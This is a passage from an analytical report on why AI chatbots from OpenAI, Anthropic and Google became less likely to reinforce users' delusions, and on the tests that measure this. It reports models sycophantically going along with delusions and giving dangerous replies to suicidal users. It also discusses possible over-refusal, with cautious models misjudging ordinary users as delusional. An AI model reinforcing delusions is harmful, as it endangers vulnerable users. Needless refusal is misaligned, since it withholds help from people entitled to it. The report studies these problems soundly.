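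But the withdrawal can't explain why later models did better, because it only returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which had the same problem. The version that went along with Lee's delusion dates from May 2024, almost a year before the withdrawn update. The April update probably made an existing problem worse and much more visible.

A more promising explanation is the update of 3 October 2025 to GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and taught the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of the behaviour it wanted became 65% to 80% less common.

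OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares this update with the version of 15 August. It includes a new test of whether the model's replies to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI had language models grade the replies. A pass means only that the reply broke no policy, which is a lower standard than responding well.

OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. This makes the tests hard, but it can also exaggerate improvement. Suppose a model fails at random in a fifth of its replies, and a researcher collects the prompts where it failed. On a second attempt, the same model will fail on only a fifth of them, which looks like an 80% improvement although the model hasn't changed. The comparison is fair only if the old version also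 answers the prompts again.

OpenAI's estimate is based on replies, so it isn't directly comparable with Transluce's rates, which are based on conversations. If the replies in a conversation were independent, a model that reinforced delusions in 82% of ten-reply conversations would need about 72% fewer reinforcing replies to reach 36%, and about 99% fewer to reach 2%. On that assumption, a reduction of 65% to 80%, even if measured from GPT-4o instead of GPT-5, would be only about enough to bring the rate of the worst older model down to that of the worst newest model, and far too small to reach the rate of the best.

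Kirgis and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that GPT-5's chat version improved between mid-August and early October 2025, which closely fits the dates of OpenAI's update. Both tests used the API, so a change to the ChatGPT app can't explain the result.

Independent tests still found problems in the updated GPT-5's replies to suicidal prompts. Briefly's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?*, a summary of a Guardian story, reports that some replies gave a crisis line, while others gave potentially dangerous information to a user who had just mentioned losing a job. There were too few tests to estimate a failure rate.

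OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which resisted Lee's delusion so well, on 11 December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, the model's overall approach to safety was largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 did better, since GPT-5 Instant had helped build the delusion in September. OpenAI most likely carried the October training over into its later models, perhaps with refinements it didn't describe.

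### How OpenAI now tests for mental health

OpenAI has also expanded its testing, which can guide improvements to its models. In September 2026 it published MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief. Clinicians from 22 countries helped write 5,262 weighted criteria for scoring the replies, or about four per conversation. The conversations range from everyday problems to emergencies, and the simulated people include teenagers and carers.

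Because the range is so wide, an overall score could hide a serious weakness in handling delusions. If, hypothetically, 5% of the conversations involved delusions, a model that failed all of those and handled the rest perfectly would still score about 95%. Anyone using MentalHealthBench to judge progress on delusions would need a separate score for them.

A second test is closer to Transluce's method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, has sections on MentalHealthBench and on mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. Tests with simulated users can catch a model that handles the first message well but starts agreeing with the user later. If a developer trains a model against its own simulated users, however, the model may handle those users better than real ones. Transluce's evaluation mostly avoided this risk, but developers' tests carry it,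 so outside tests remain necessary.

In its August update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs mental health tests at the lowest reasoning setting its models use in deployment, because that setting covers the vast majority of use. This is sensible, since a model that reasons at length might detect that a user hasn't slept for days, but that won't help someone who gets an instant reply. OpenAI also added its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in the same update.

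### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic told Axios that it had invested heavily in "expert-informed training" and in classifiers that recognise signs of crisis. The training could have reduced delusion reinforcement through the API. Classifiers that display a crisis line in Claude's app could not have had this effect, but they may still help people who use the app.

The statement does not specify what the experts contributed or which models received the training, so it can't be matched to a particular improvement. Outside tests narrow down the timing a little. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did badly in Transluce's evaluation, while Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was one of the two safest models in the experiment with Lee. If the two tests are comparable, Anthropic changed something important within about six months. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in the same period, but that doesn't show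 that the two companies made the same changes, because both faced similar news coverage and could learn from the same public tests.

Google's Megan Jones Bell told Axios that the company had for years helped people find good information and crisis support, and was applying the same "research-backed approach" to its AI tools. She was mainly describing help for people already looking for support, and she named no change in how Google trains Gemini to respond to a delusion. Whatever improved Gemini Pro between versions 2.5 and 3.1 apparently didn't carry over to the smaller Flash-Lite, which got worse in the test by Moore and colleagues.

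### Changes to the model and changes to the app

The two kinds of change are easy to confuse in OpenAI's October 2025 update. *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations*, an article from the digital mental health network eMHIC, reports that the update also sent sensitive conversations to reasoning models. A better answer in ChatGPT could therefore come from either change.

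| Change | Where it acts | Could it lower the rates seen through the API? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the April 2025 update to GPT-4o | Model | No, it restored an earlier GPT-4o |
| OpenAI trains GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress | Model | Yes |
| OpenAI sends sensitive chats to reasoning models | App | No |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | App | No, but fewer people use GPT-4o |
| Anthropic's expert-informed training | Model | Yes |
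| Anthropic's crisis classifiers | App, as far as its statement shows | Probably not |
| Google's crisis information and support | Not specified | Unclear |

Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT may have protected more people than some of the training did, because users there could no longer choose it. The removal didn't improve the model, which still reinforces delusions through the API, so a comparison of models can't measure this benefit.

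A developer can change API results only by changing the model or by running filters on its API. A filter may have caused Claude Fable 5's empty replies in DistressBench. An empty reply can't reinforce a delusion, so such filters could lower a model's rate of delusion reinforcement without improving its judgement. But Fable 5 gave empty replies in only 7.5% of conversations, far too few to account for the fall of at least 33 percentage points between the older models and the newest.

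### What caused the fall

Training on better examples of how to respond to distress is the most plausible cause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe training of this kind, and the timing of OpenAI's October update is consistent with it. But the developers changed many other things between GPT-4o and the models of 2026, including the text the models learned from, their size and the amount of reasoning they do. The companies' accounts don't separate the effects of these changes.

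General capability is a weaker explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro and the models Luthra tested could identify the problem when asked separately but still went along with the delusions in conversation. More knowledge probably helps a model recognise a delusion, but the model also has to respond accordingly.

News coverage may also have helped, since reports of "AI psychosis" spread widely in 2025 and later models could have learned from them to recognize when a chatbot is feeding a delusion. Spiral-Bench and similar tests also gave developers a public score to improve. This is speculation. It would explain why models from different companies improved at about the same time without the companies copying each other's methods, but not why the Grok models of late 2025 and 2026 still did so badly.

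A few experiments change one factor at a time. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), cited by Chandra and colleagues, found that training language models to be warmer and more empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues inserted biases into preference data and found that the resulting differences in reward predicted whether agreement would rise or fall. Both results support the idea that training can cause sycophancy, but they don't show which change made GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 safer.

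Aquilina and colleagues changed only the models' instructions, and telling them to check for a delusion helped where telling them to check for distress did not. If training works similarly, teaching models to recognise the false belief may matter more than teaching them sympathy. OpenAI's description of its October update emphasises distress, so it would be useful to know how much of the training dealt with delusions.

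It may not be possible to divide the credit cleanly between changes. If a model reinforces delusions in 80% of conversations and two changes each halve the rate, the first lowers it by 40 percentage points, to 40%, and the second by 20 points, to 20%. Each change's contribution therefore depends on which one the developer made first.

Developers could settle much of this by training copies of one model that differ only in the changes under study. Testing two changes would take four copies: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. Developers could then run all four with Transluce's published users. Outside researchers could do the same with an open-weight model at much lower cost, although the result might not carry over to GPT-6 or Claude.

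### Refusals, coldness and the loss of GPT-4o

Making a model more careful with delusions can make it worse for other users, who far outnumber people with delusions. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, a billion weekly users would include 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a more cautious model wrongly treated just 1% of the others as delusional, that would affect about 10 million people a week, or 14 for every person with such signs. They would include people writing thrillers and people whose former employers really were behaving badly.

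The usual safety scores don't show this drawback. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) measures refusal separately, using 610 mental health conversations that clinicians selected from one of OpenAI's larger health benchmarks. Three language models from different companies judged the replies of 20 models. The best models were statistically tied, so refusal rates may be more useful for choosing between them than small differences in score.

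Users may also find a more careful model cold. The experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggests that warmth and sycophancy are linked in training, which would force developers to choose between a warmer model and a less sycophantic one. But the two don't always go together. With Lee, GPT-4o was the least warm model and accepted his delusion, while Claude Opus 4.5 resisted it and still showed concern for him.

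Losing GPT-4o hurt people who had become attached to it. At the end, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that figure understates demand because free users could no longer select it. An abrupt replacement could itself distress someone isolated and unwell, even if the new model gives better answers.

OpenAI has since tried to make such attachments less likely. eMHIC reports that the company's guidelines for its models now emphasise support for real-world relationships and discourage emotional over-reliance on ChatGPT. These guidelines go against a commercial incentive, since people tend to spend more time with a chatbot that agrees with them. Applying them also takes judgement, because advice to see friends more often can help a user who has drifted away from them but may feel like another rejection to someone who has none.
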